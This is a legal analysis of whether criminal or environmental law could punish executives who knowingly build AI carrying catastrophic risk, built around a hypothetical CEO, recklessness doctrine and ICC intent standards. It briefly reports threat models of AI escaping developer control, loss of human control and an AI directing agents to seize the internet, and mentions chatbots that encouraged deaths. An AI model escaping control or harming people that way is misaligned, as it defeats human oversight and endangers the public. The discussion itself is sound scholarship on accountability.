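# Could International Criminal or Environmental Law Reach Those Who Recklessly Create Catastrophic AI Risk?

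## What is being asked, and which bodies of law could answer it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, through misuse or loss of human control, kills very many people or does comparable lasting damage. Part of that risk comes from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The heads of several of these companies have warned of disaster but continue to build the models. The legal question is whether existing law could punish a person, hold a state responsible or make anyone pay compensation for knowingly exposing everyone else to this danger.

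Two fields of international law seem like the natural places to look. International criminal law punishes individuals for a short list of grave crimes. International environmental law is a less obvious fit for software, but it developed in response to fumes and fallout that crossed borders, and its lawyers have spent decades on dangers that start in one country and threaten another, often before anyone can measure them. Each country also has its ordinary criminal and civil law to fall back on.

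### The danger, and the argument over its size

No single threshold defines catastrophic harm. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

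*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts over three rounds, used a threshold far above fifty deaths, the scale of a bad factory fire. Its examples were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030 under business as usual. But the risks included inequality and environmental harm, and a financial loss alone could qualify, so the result is little evidence of how likely mass death is.

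An AI system might kill people on a large scale through malicious use, such as help with a biological weapon, or through a malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which over 100 experts guided, treats these risks separately. The most extreme malfunction is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Deployment depends directly on human decisions, which are what law usually regulates. The report found that the systems of its time lacked the necessary capabilities, but its evidence dates from before December 2025 and so predates the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

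Experts disagree extremely widely about the size of the risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists recent estimates from current and former laboratory staff, which also vary. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology.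 These estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so their average would be meaningless. Others consider the scenario implausible because they think AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that most experts who warn of extinction do not call it likely. These experts hold that the risk is unclear and that nobody can rule it out. Because AI has never caused an extinction, a court would have to rely on expert opinion rather than observed frequencies. How much this weakens a case depends on what the court must decide. A criminal trial would focus largely on what the accused believed at the time, while a claim against a state would focus more on what a careful government should have concluded from the evidence.

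The conduct at issue is that of a person who sees that their work on AI could cause a catastrophe, would much prefer that it didn't, and goes ahead anyway. A government can be in a similar position if it knows of the danger and lets the work continue. Someone who uses a model to plan a massacre is a different case, because they intend the deaths and ordinary murder law already covers that. An engineer whose work leads to a disaster that nobody could have foreseen also falls outside the question.

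### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a company in California trains a frontier model using more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold above which SB 53 applies. Part of the training runs in a data centre in a member state of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The chief executive, a citizen of an ICC member state, has written that there is a 5% chance the system will kill most people, but goes ahead anyway, citing the system's expected benefits and the rivals who are building the same thing.

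In variant A, nothing has yet gone wrong. In variant B, a malfunction has killed 10,000 people in several countries.

The story includes the data centre and the chief executive's citizenship because the United States is not a member of the ICC. The invented executive's estimate of 5% matches the median in the 2023 survey and is lower than that of at least one real chief executive. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as putting the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%.

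Both variants are necessary because A has the larger expected death toll, while B is the kind of event that courts know how to handle. About eight billion people are alive. If "most people" means at least half of them, a 5% chance of killing them amounts to an expected toll of at least 200 million (0.05 × 4 billion), which is 20,000 times the number of dead in B. But B has victims, a date and a chain of causes to prove, whereas a prosecutor in A would have only the chief executive's written statement and a working computer system.

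In Variant B, the chief executive wrote about the death of most people, but the disaster that followed was much smaller and may have had a different mechanism. Anyone who used the written warning to prove knowledge would have to show that it covered the malfunction that actually happened.

### Punishment, state responsibility, compensation

"Liable" can mean several things, and much confusion about AI and international law comes from running them together.

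A prosecutor must prove that a particular person did something a criminal law forbade, with the state of mind that the law requires. In the hypothetical case, the obvious candidate is the chief executive, though directors and senior engineers took part in the same decision. Criminal law is also the least flexible branch. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the ICC, a person is criminally responsible only if their conduct was a crime within the court's jurisdiction when it took place (International Criminal Court, 2021). Judges must interpret definitions of crimes strictly, may not extend them by analogy, and must resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused. At the core of these rules is the legality principle, which forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime at the time. The rules matter a good deal for AI, a technology that the treaty's drafters never had in mind.

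Under the law of state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation must stop the breach and make good the damage, but nobody goes to prison. In the invented case, the states that might be responsible are the United States, where the company is based, and the country that hosts the data centre. Neither government trained the model, so a claimant would have to show either that the law treats the company's conduct as the state's own (attribution) or that the state failed in its own duty to keep the company in check.

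Compensation is money for those who suffered harm. The most direct way to get it is for victims to sue the company in a national court. A state that has broken international law may also owe compensation to another state, and the Rome Statute has an article on reparations to victims. In variant A, there is almost no harm to compensate. Compensation would be useless for the outcome the chief executive wrote about, since few people would be left to claim it and there would probably be nobody to pay it.

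One decision can trigger all of these at once. The Rome Statute provides that its rules on individual guilt do not affect the responsibility of states, so neither convicting nor acquitting the chief executive would relieve a government of responsibility.

### Where international law comes from

International law has no single legislature, so lawyers trying to find out whether a rule exists usually begin with Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice. It requires the court to apply treaties, international custom and general principles of law. It also lists earlier judgments and the writings of leading scholars, but only as "subsidiary means" of working out what the rules are.

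A treaty binds the states that join it. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. Druzin and his co-authors describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI, but it does not specifically address the risk of human extinction.

Customary international law can bind a state that has never signed a treaty on the subject. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, defines it in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* as unwritten law that derives from practice accepted as law. The Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, explains that states must generally behave in a certain way and must do so because they believe the law requires it. If governments warned one another about dangerous AI projects only out of courtesy, no customary rule would exist. A claim against the United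 States over the invented company would probably rely heavily on custom.

General principles are broad rules, such as the duty to act in good faith, that judges use to fill gaps in the law. Many of them are common to the world's legal systems.

According to Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, a candidate rule may count as international law if one or more of the recognised sources attests it. Much of what people say about AI and international law currently fails that test. The Rome Statute is in force, but a crime of ecocide before the ICC, which would cover severe damage to the environment, is only a proposal, as is the draft treaty against premature superintelligence that quotes Amodei. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that the warnings of technology leaders demand urgent international efforts to regulate AI, but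 states remain free to ignore that argument.

Some arguments are hard to classify as either readings of existing law or proposals for new law. Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. They base this obligation on the human right to life together with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They maintain that this is already a general principle of international law, though they concede that lawyers still dispute its exact contours. If they are wrong about existing law, their argument is still a good proposal for a new rule.

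National law is easier to identify, because a legislature enacts it and publishes the text. SB 53 became law in California in September 2025, and its findings list loss of control as a possible source of catastrophe. The law mostly requires disclosure and sets no level of risk above which a company must stop. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

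### Two courts in The Hague

Two courts with similar names sit in the same Dutch city and do quite different work.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) has jurisdiction over four crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It can try only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies. A case can begin when a member state or the UN Security Council refers a situation to the prosecutor, or when the prosecutor opens an investigation with the judges' permission. Unless the Security Council made the referral, the court generally needs a link to a state that accepts its jurisdiction, either because the conduct took place there or because the accused is a citizen of that state. Even when these conditions are met, the ICC cannot take a case that a country with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting.

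Only states can be parties to cases before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal judicial organ of the United Nations. The court has 15 judges and no prosecutor, and it cannot start a case itself. It can hear a dispute only if the states concerned have consented, through a special agreement, a treaty clause (more than 300 treaties contain one) or a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. Its judgments are final and bind the states in the case. It also gives non-binding advisory opinions on legal questions when authorised UN bodies request them. In variant B, a country whose citizens died could take up their case as its own, but only against another state.

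Neither court can therefore hear a claim against the company that trained the model. For that, a claimant needs a national court.

The routes differ most over whether harm must already have happened, which is the difference between variants A and B.

| Route | Whom it targets | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing ICC crimes (in force) | Individuals | Usually, though the Rome Statute also covers attempts |
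| Ecocide as an ICC crime (proposed) | Individuals | No, under the best-known draft |
| Duty to prevent harm to other states (in force as custom) | States | The duty applies beforehand; lawyers dispute whether a breach requires harm |
| Precautionary principle (legal status disputed) | States | No |
| State responsibility (in force) | States | Depends on the rule broken; yes for compensation |
| National criminal law (in force, varies by country) | Individuals and, in many countries, companies | Yes for homicide; no for crimes that consist in creating a danger |
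| National civil claims (in force, vary by country) | Mainly companies | Yes for damages; a threat can be enough for an order to stop |
| A new crime of endangering humanity (proposed) | Individuals | No |

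## What counts as recklessness, and would knowingly building a dangerous AI system meet it?

The chief executive in the invented case does not want anyone to die, but criminal law can still hold such a person at fault. The seriousness of the fault depends on what they knew about the danger, what attitude they took to it and whether they had a good enough reason to take the risk.

### From purpose to negligence

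American lawyers usually start from the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a draft statute that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, adopted in 1962 for states to copy. The code is not itself law, but by 1984 it had influenced 34 new state codes. California, where the hypothetical company is based, drafted a new code but never enacted it.

The code has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Germany and many other civil-law countries also recognise dolus eventualis, a level between knowledge and recklessness.

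| Level of fault | State of mind about a death |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's aim is to kill |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that their conduct will kill |
| Dolus eventualis (civil law) | The person sees that their conduct may kill and accepts it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death |
| Negligence | The person should see such a risk but does not |

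Only dolus eventualis and recklessness could fit the chief executive's state of mind. The executive is not trying to kill anyone, which rules out purpose, and thinks mass death is 5% likely, which is too far below practical certainty to count as knowledge. Negligence in the code's sense is also ruled out, because the executive saw the risk and wrote it down.

To be reckless under the code, a person must be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregard it. Disregarding it must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, which keeps everyday carelessness out of the criminal courts.

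In English law, a person is reckless about a result if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to them, to take that risk, as E-lawresources' *R v G & R* sets out. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, adopted this test in 2003 in R v G. Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, assuming that the flames would die out. The fire did more than £1 million of damage. The court quashed the boys' convictions and abolished a rule under which people could be reckless without having thought about the risk at all. The new test sets no minimum level of risk. Instead, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness*, an Australian review that compared several countries, the requirement of unreasonableness limits which risks count.

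German law treats dolus eventualis as a form of intent, one of three that Hefendehl (2024) lists in his lecture notes, *Der subjektive Unrechtstatbestand*. Under the German courts' formula, offenders have this form of intent if they recognise that death is possible and not wholly remote, and approve of it or at least come to terms with it for the sake of some other goal. Someone who seriously trusts that nobody will die is only consciously negligent, but a vague hope that things will work out does not rule out intent. Willumat points out that, in the case of a fatal street race in Berlin, this distinction separated a life sentence for murder from at most five years for negligent killing.

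In that case, two men raced each other through the city in 2016 and killed another driver. A Berlin court gave both men life sentences. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld one man's murder conviction on the basis of dolus eventualis and overturned the other's, DW reported. One difficulty was that the racers had also endangered themselves, which suggests that they expected not to crash. The court answered, in *Zur Bedeutung der Eigengefährdung für das Vorliegen von bedingtem Tötungsvorsatz* (2020), that an offender may accept one course of events while trusting that another, which he thinks more dangerous to himself, will not happen.

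This reasoning could matter for AI because, if most people died, the chief executive would probably be one of them. A defence lawyer would argue that nobody gambles with their own life unless they trust in a good outcome. But the executive might have come to terms with a malfunction that kills 10,000 strangers, as in variant B, while trusting that the larger catastrophe would not happen, so a German prosecutor could find the smaller disaster easier to prosecute. Even then, someone who thinks a good outcome is 95% likely can plausibly say that they trusted in it, and conscious negligence is probably the more likely finding. The line between accepting a possible harm and trusting that it won't happen also matters at the ICC, whose default standard of fault is stricter than recklessness.

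### What the heads of AI companies have said

Prosecutors usually have to infer from the circumstances what an accused person was thinking, but with AI, several of the people concerned have described their thinking to reporters.

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). In September 2025 Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Sundar Pichai of Google said earlier that year that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

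The same article quotes Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%. Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well, but that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't and would at least like to be alive to see it. Coming to terms with a bad outcome is close to the German formula for dolus eventualis. But Musk did not say that the bad outcome was mass death, and an offhand remark is weak evidence of a settled attitude.

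The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In September Amodei warned that an AI might be able, in six months to a year, to direct a large group of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). That month Amodei and Altman also warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*). *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports statements from two other senior figures. Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone built it without better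 methods of alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend), and wrote that most people could then die.

In its October filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told potential investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages.

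All this would easily prove that these people knew of a danger from AI in general, but it proves less about any particular system. The 2023 statement gave no probability, described no mechanism and named no product. Amodei gave his 25% figure in answer to a question about the future of AI as a whole. The investor warning comes closer to the company's own work, but lawyers write such passages to protect companies from shareholder lawsuits, and they tend to list every risk they can think of. The warning is better evidence of what the company knew than of what any one person believed.

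Some statements make awareness of the risk harder to prove. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that Altman had become more optimistic in public by 2025, and a court would look at what the accused thought when they acted. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has himself given a figure of 10 to 20%, calls all such numbers wild guesses in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). But a guess can be enough for awareness, just as a person can know that a gun may be loaded without knowing the odds.

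The invented chief executive wrote about their own system and gave a number. None of the public statements above does both, but a prosecutor could demand internal emails and test reports that might.

### How large must the risk be?

In *People v. Hall* (2000), the Colorado Supreme Court held that a risk can be substantial even when its probability is well below 50%, because a court must weigh the likelihood of the harm together with its magnitude. The judges gave the example of a person who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at someone's head and pulls the trigger. The defendant, Nathan Hall, was a lift operator and former ski racer who lost control at high speed on Vail mountain in April 1997, hit a skier named Allen Cobb and killed him. A district court had upheld the dismissal of the manslaughter charge because a death had not been more likely than not, and the Supreme Court reversed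 that decision.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, uses the same image for AI. In AFP's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, he accuses governments of letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". The comparison is easy to calculate if "most people" again means at least half of eight billion.

| | One bullet, six chambers | The invented case |
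|---|---|---|
| Chance of the fatal outcome | 16.7% | 5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1 | At least 4 billion |
| Expected deaths | 0.17 | At least 200 million |
| Risk to each person exposed | 1 in 6 | At least 1 in 40 |

The AI system is less than a third as likely to kill as the revolver, but its expected death toll is more than a billion times higher. Even for a single person, a 1 in 40 chance of death is far more than anyone would accept from an aeroplane.

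Simply multiplying the probability of harm by the number of deaths, though, would lead to absurd results. A one in 24 billion chance of killing four billion people has the same expected death toll as the revolver, and if taking that chance were reckless, much ordinary science would be criminal. The Colorado court told juries to weigh probability and severity rather than multiply them, and it kept the requirement of a gross deviation from reasonable care. Some risks must be too remote to count, however many lives are at stake. *People v. Hall* doesn't set that threshold, but 5% is probably far above it.

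A more serious weakness is that the 5% figure is an opinion. The odds with a revolver can be calculated by counting its chambers, but experts' estimates of AI risk differ enormously. A prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the risk was substantial, and the defense could call respected experts who disagree. The executive's memo is strong evidence of what the executive believed, but much weaker evidence that the belief was correct.

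Judges can also be more willing than juries to see recklessness. After the Supreme Court sent Hall to trial, the jury convicted him only of criminally negligent homicide, and he got 90 days in jail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Backs Conviction in Skier-Collision Killing*.

### Benefits and rivals

A surgeon is not reckless to perform an operation that has a 75% chance of killing the patient if the patient will certainly die without it, because the purpose justifies the risk. The Colorado judges took this example from the drafters of the Model Penal Code. The chief executive would argue that the risk of building the AI system is also justified, because the system might cure diseases and make everyone richer.

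This argument has force, because some 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could prevent a large share of those deaths, more people would die if it were delayed. But the system can provide that benefit only in the 95% of cases in which it doesn't kill most people. To offset 200 million expected deaths, in those cases it would have to save more than 210 million lives (200 million ÷ 0.95) that a slower, safer project would not have saved. The surgeon also endangers only the patient, who stands to gain and has normally agreed to the operation. Most of the people the company endangers would otherwise have gone on living, and it never asked them.

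Courts have no formula for how likely harm must be before ignoring it is reckless, but the High Court of Australia came close to a sliding scale in Aubrey. As the Victorian Law Reform Commission explains, the court held that when an act has no social value, such as ripping out a gas meter to steal the coins, a person who ignores even a bare possibility of harm is reckless. When the act has some value, there must be a "real possibility" of harm. AI research has value, so a far-fetched scenario would not be enough, but a developer would struggle to call its own 5% estimate far-fetched.

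The executive also argues that rivals would build the system anyway. Russell believes that the heads of the main AI companies would all like to "disarm" but cannot alone, because their investors would fire them. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic stresses in its prospectus that it needs to keep releasing models to stay competitive.

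Competitive pressure is a weak defence. The Model Penal Code's defence of duress requires a threat of unlawful force, and losing a job or a market does not qualify. Companies also cannot excuse themselves by arguing that somebody else would have done the same harm. If they could, every company in the race could point to the others and none would be at fault.

A better version of the argument is about consequences. Suppose someone will build the system whatever the executive decides. If the executive's company is more careful than its rivals, going ahead might add very little to the danger, or even reduce it. Building the system more safely than a rival would is a respectable purpose, and a jury could reasonably consider it when deciding whether the risk was justified.

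A company may argue that it reduces the overall risk by building the system before less careful competitors do. The best evidence of whether this is true would be the company's record, such as whether it has ever delayed a model because of a bad test result and whether it shares safety research with competitors. The company can also speed up the race by joining it, and so create some of the pressure that it later cites as an excuse. The Model Penal Code has a separate defence for people who do harm to avoid a greater evil, but those who recklessly brought about the dilemma cannot use it against a charge of recklessness.

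Public calls for restraint help the defence somewhat. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those calling for a general slowdown in September 2026. One would expect such calls from people who sincerely think they cannot stop alone, but the calls also confirm that these leaders know about the danger.

### Sincere disbelief

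Martindale reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, calls the worries "made up". A developer who sincerely thinks so could at most be negligent, not reckless, however wrong they turn out to be. Under the Model Penal Code, a mistake is a defence if it rules out the state of mind that the crime requires. The Colorado judges also said that a person who is unaware of a risk is not reckless, even if they should have been aware of it. In R v G, Lord Bingham thought it neither moral nor just to convict people because of what someone else would have realised.

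Awkwardly, this makes an executive who warned the public about the risk easier to convict than one who dismissed it, even if both built the same system with the same precautions. If prosecutors began to use this law, company lawyers would presumably advise everyone to stop giving estimates of the risk.

Courts can infer from a person's background that they were aware of a risk. The Colorado judges thought Hall's training as a racer could help show that he understood the danger of skiing out of control. An AI executive who has read years of alarming test results would likewise have trouble claiming that the possibility of disaster never occurred to them. But the court must infer what the person actually believed, not what a more sensible person would have believed.

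A person who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, rather than zero, is aware of a risk, and with four billion lives at stake it amounts to 4,000 expected deaths. But that person might well escape conviction. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes the English Law Commission's view that the accused's own estimate of the likelihood is what matters, and few juries would call it a gross deviation to run a one-in-a-million risk for a valuable purpose.

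Other developers accept that the danger is large but believe that their own lab lowers it. The Model Penal Code's explanatory notes give the example of a person who kills deliberately in the genuine but careless belief that it is necessary to save their own life. The code treats the killer's fault as negligence. By the same logic, an executive who sincerely but carelessly believed that building the system made everyone safer would be negligent rather than reckless. An executive who realised that this belief might well be wrong, and did not check, would still be reckless. Someone whose fortune depends on the belief has a strong motive to hold it, so a jury would probably want to know how hard the executive had tried to test it.

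### With a death and without one

In variant B, 10,000 people are dead and the natural charge is homicide. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing is manslaughter, or murder if it shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. Other systems require more for murder. In England, recklessness is not enough. In New South Wales, the accused must have foreseen that death was probable, so someone who put the risk at 5% would not meet the test.

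The executive's memo was about billions of deaths rather than thousands, but under the Model Penal Code, a person who foresaw a more extensive harm than the one that happened is still responsible for the one that happened. A difference in how the harm came about is a bigger problem for the prosecution, because the actual harm must be of the same kind as the foreseen harm and not "too remote or accidental" to bear on guilt. If the executive feared that the system would escape human control, and it instead made an ordinary error while running hospital equipment, the defence could argue that the harm didn't meet this test.

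In variant A nobody has died, so there is no homicide. Many American states have endangerment offences for such situations. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanour, a minor crime, to recklessly engage in conduct that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person* uses the same words. The phrase "may place" would help a prosecutor who cannot prove how dangerous an AI system is. Maine's *Reckless conduct* is narrower, because the accused must create a substantial risk of serious injury. California has no general offence of this type and relies on laws against particular dangers, such as reckless driving.

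In *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, Robinson argues that laws following the Model Penal Code describe the guilty state of mind but never define which risks people may not create. An AI company could not learn from Pennsylvania's statute, for example, whether it may train its next model. In *People v. Griego* (2018), the Colorado Supreme Court considered whether laws on attempted reckless crimes against "another person" require a discernible individual at risk. Such a requirement would be easy to meet for a system that might kill most people, since prosecutors could name almost anyone as a person at risk.

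The AI researcher David Krueger argued in 2026 that laws of this kind may already cover AI development. His examples of endangerment include firing a gun into the air, fleeing from the police with an unwilling passenger in the car, and building a bridge out of bad materials. He thinks AI companies similarly do shoddy work on safety-critical systems. Krueger is not a lawyer and bases his argument on conversations and his own searches, but case law offers some support. The Colorado judges cited a Connecticut decision about a man who wired a 120-volt heater to a 240-volt circuit. Installing heaters is normally safe, but doing it that badly created a substantial risk of a catastrophic fire. A prosecutor would similarly have to show what was wrong with the particular training run, because "training an AI model", like "installing a heater", does not by itself describe a dangerous act.

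Krueger himself expects American courts to hesitate. He thinks they dislike speculating about what might kill people and prefer to stop people from repeating roughly the same behaviour that has killed before. A court that has punished a dangerous car chase could easily apply the same reasoning to a van, and probably to a boat, but a frontier model is much less similar. Krueger suggests narrowing the gap by citing deaths in which chatbots have already played a part, or by comparing an AI system to a dangerous animal whose owner has failed to restrain it. Florida's attorney general has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI because a gunman who killed two people at a university allegedly used ChatGPT in planning the attack. Krueger concludes that an endangerment case over extinction would be highly unusual but winnable if the facts about AI were widely known and accepted, and that another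 country, perhaps Canada, might be a better place to bring one.

The chatbot deaths would probably help less than he hopes. In each, a model encouraged or assisted one person, so they provide little evidence about whether a future system could escape control and kill billions. The skiing case offers more support for a novel prosecution, since Hall was the first skier in the United States to be convicted over a fatal collision. But Cobb was already dead when that case began, and the jurors did not need an expert to explain the danger of a fast skier hitting someone.

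## Could the International Criminal Court prosecute under the crimes it already has?

Many national codes make it a crime to endanger people, but the Rome Statute has no general offence of that kind. The ICC prosecutor would have to charge the chief executive with genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or aggression, and would usually have to prove a state of mind well above recklessness. The location of the data centre and the executive's citizenship probably give the court jurisdiction, so the difficulty is meeting the definitions of these crimes.

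### Genocide, war crimes and aggression

A genocide charge would fail for lack of intent. Under the Rome Statute, the offender must intend to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such", at least in part. A catastrophe that killed most people would destroy many such groups, but the chief executive would not have singled out their members, and humanity as a whole is not one of the groups the statute covers.

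A war crime must take place during an armed conflict and be connected with it, so the invented company's training of a commercial model in peacetime doesn't qualify. One war crime would otherwise come close if frontier AI is regarded as an experiment on the public. It prohibits medical or scientific experiments that are not in the subjects' interest and that kill them or "seriously endanger" their health. However, it doesn't protect the general public, because the victims must be "in the power of an adverse party", as prisoners of war are.

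Aggression means a state's use of armed force against another state in clear violation of the UN Charter. Only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, and the chief executive does not have that power. A president who let the project go ahead would be senior enough, but permitting a training run is not a use of armed force.

### An attack on a civilian population

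Crimes against humanity are the best candidate, because they require neither a war nor hostility to a particular group. Under Article 7, acts such as murder, extermination and torture become crimes against humanity when someone commits them as part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, and knows of the attack.

Some of this would be easy to prove in variant B. Ten thousand deaths in several countries are widespread, and nearly all the dead would be civilians. The "attack" need not be military under the court's Elements of Crimes, which the judges apply together with the Statute. Article 7 defines an attack as a course of conduct that involves committing the listed acts many times, in line with a state's or organisation's policy "to commit such attack".

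The company may well be an organisation in this sense. In 2010, the ICC's judges disagreed about what counts as an organisation when deciding whether to allow an investigation into the violence after Kenya's 2007 election. The majority thought it was any group capable of acts that violate basic human values. Judge Hans-Peter Kaul dissented because he thought the group had to resemble a state. A company with thousands of staff and a system that might kill most people could pass the majority's test but would probably fail Kaul's.

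The policy must be to attack civilians, whereas the policy the company's board adopted when it approved the training run was to build and sell a product. Under the Elements of Crimes, the organisation must "actively promote or encourage" the attack. In exceptional cases, deliberate inaction can count if the organisation means it to encourage an attack, but a court cannot infer a policy from inaction alone. A company that skips safety tests to save time isn't trying to encourage an attack.

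A prosecutor might reply that exposing every civilian on earth to a 5% chance of death, as the company's plan does, is bad enough to count as an attack. But the attack must be "directed against" civilians, and the ICC's judges have held that this means civilians must be its primary object and not just its incidental victims. The people who die in variant B are incidental victims in this sense, as were the thousands killed by the gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal in 1984. Managers there were convicted under Indian law of causing death by negligence.

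The definition is also circular in a way that hurts the prosecution. An attack consists of murders or other listed acts, but a death is a murder only if somebody had the necessary state of mind. Deaths caused without that state of mind are therefore not an attack, even if there are ten thousand of them.

### Knowing that people will die

Article 30 sets the state of mind for every crime in the Statute unless another provision sets a different one. The accused must mean to engage in the conduct, and this requirement is met here because training a frontier model is deliberate. For a consequence such as death, the accused must either mean to cause it or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The executive does not meet this second requirement because they think only that death may occur.

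The court's judges at first disagreed on how much this difference matters. In January 2007, one panel sent Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, to trial for using child soldiers. It thought Article 30 included dolus eventualis, so it was enough to see a risk and accept it. If the risk was low, the accused had to have accepted it clearly or expressly. Under this reading, the executive's memo would have been damaging evidence.

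A different panel rejected the idea in 2009, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had killed, raped and looted in the Central African Republic while helping its president to stay in power. Relying on the words "will occur" and the history of the negotiations, the judges held that Article 30 requires the accused to see the consequence as virtually certain, which excludes both dolus eventualis and recklessness. They found that Bemba had at most foreseen his soldiers' crimes as a possibility and accepted it for the sake of his political goal. They refused to send him to trial as a perpetrator, but let the case continue on the basis of his duties as a commander.

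That description of Bemba would fit the chief executive quite well, with the benefits of AI in place of the political goal.

The judges who convicted Lubanga in 2012 followed the Bemba ruling and dropped the 2007 approach. They accepted that predicting a consequence always involves thinking about risk, but added that a low risk would not be enough. The appeals judges confirmed the standard of virtual certainty in 2014. In *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, Coco (2026) expects this standard to be hard to meet with AI, because the systems often behave in ways their makers did not predict.

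A 5% risk is far from virtual certainty, and an executive who believed Marcus Williams's 70% estimate would also fall short of it. The treaty's text supports this result, surprising as it is for a court that tries the world's worst crimes. Article 31 allows intoxication as an excuse in some circumstances, but not for people who got drunk voluntarily and "disregarded the risk" that they would commit a crime. Since the drafters wrote recklessness into that article, its absence from Article 30 looks deliberate.

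### The Yugoslavia tribunal's wider reading

Other international judges have applied a lower standard. The UN tribunal set up in 1993 to try crimes committed during the wars in the former Yugoslavia held that a person can attack civilians "wilfully" by being reckless. It did so in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo. Coco traces this reading to the Red Cross's commentary on a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which "wilfully" covers a person who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The tribunal's appeals judges took the same approach in 2008 in the case of Pavle Strugar, a general convicted over the shelling of Dubrovnik.

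The tribunal went further in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It held that a person who joins a common criminal plan is also guilty of crimes other members commit outside the plan, if those crimes were a foreseeable result of the plan and the person willingly took that risk. Critics call this guilt by association. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) report in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the UN-backed court in Cambodia refused to apply the doctrine because it had no basis in customary law in 1975. The Rome Statute does not mention the doctrine, and the ICC has never used it.

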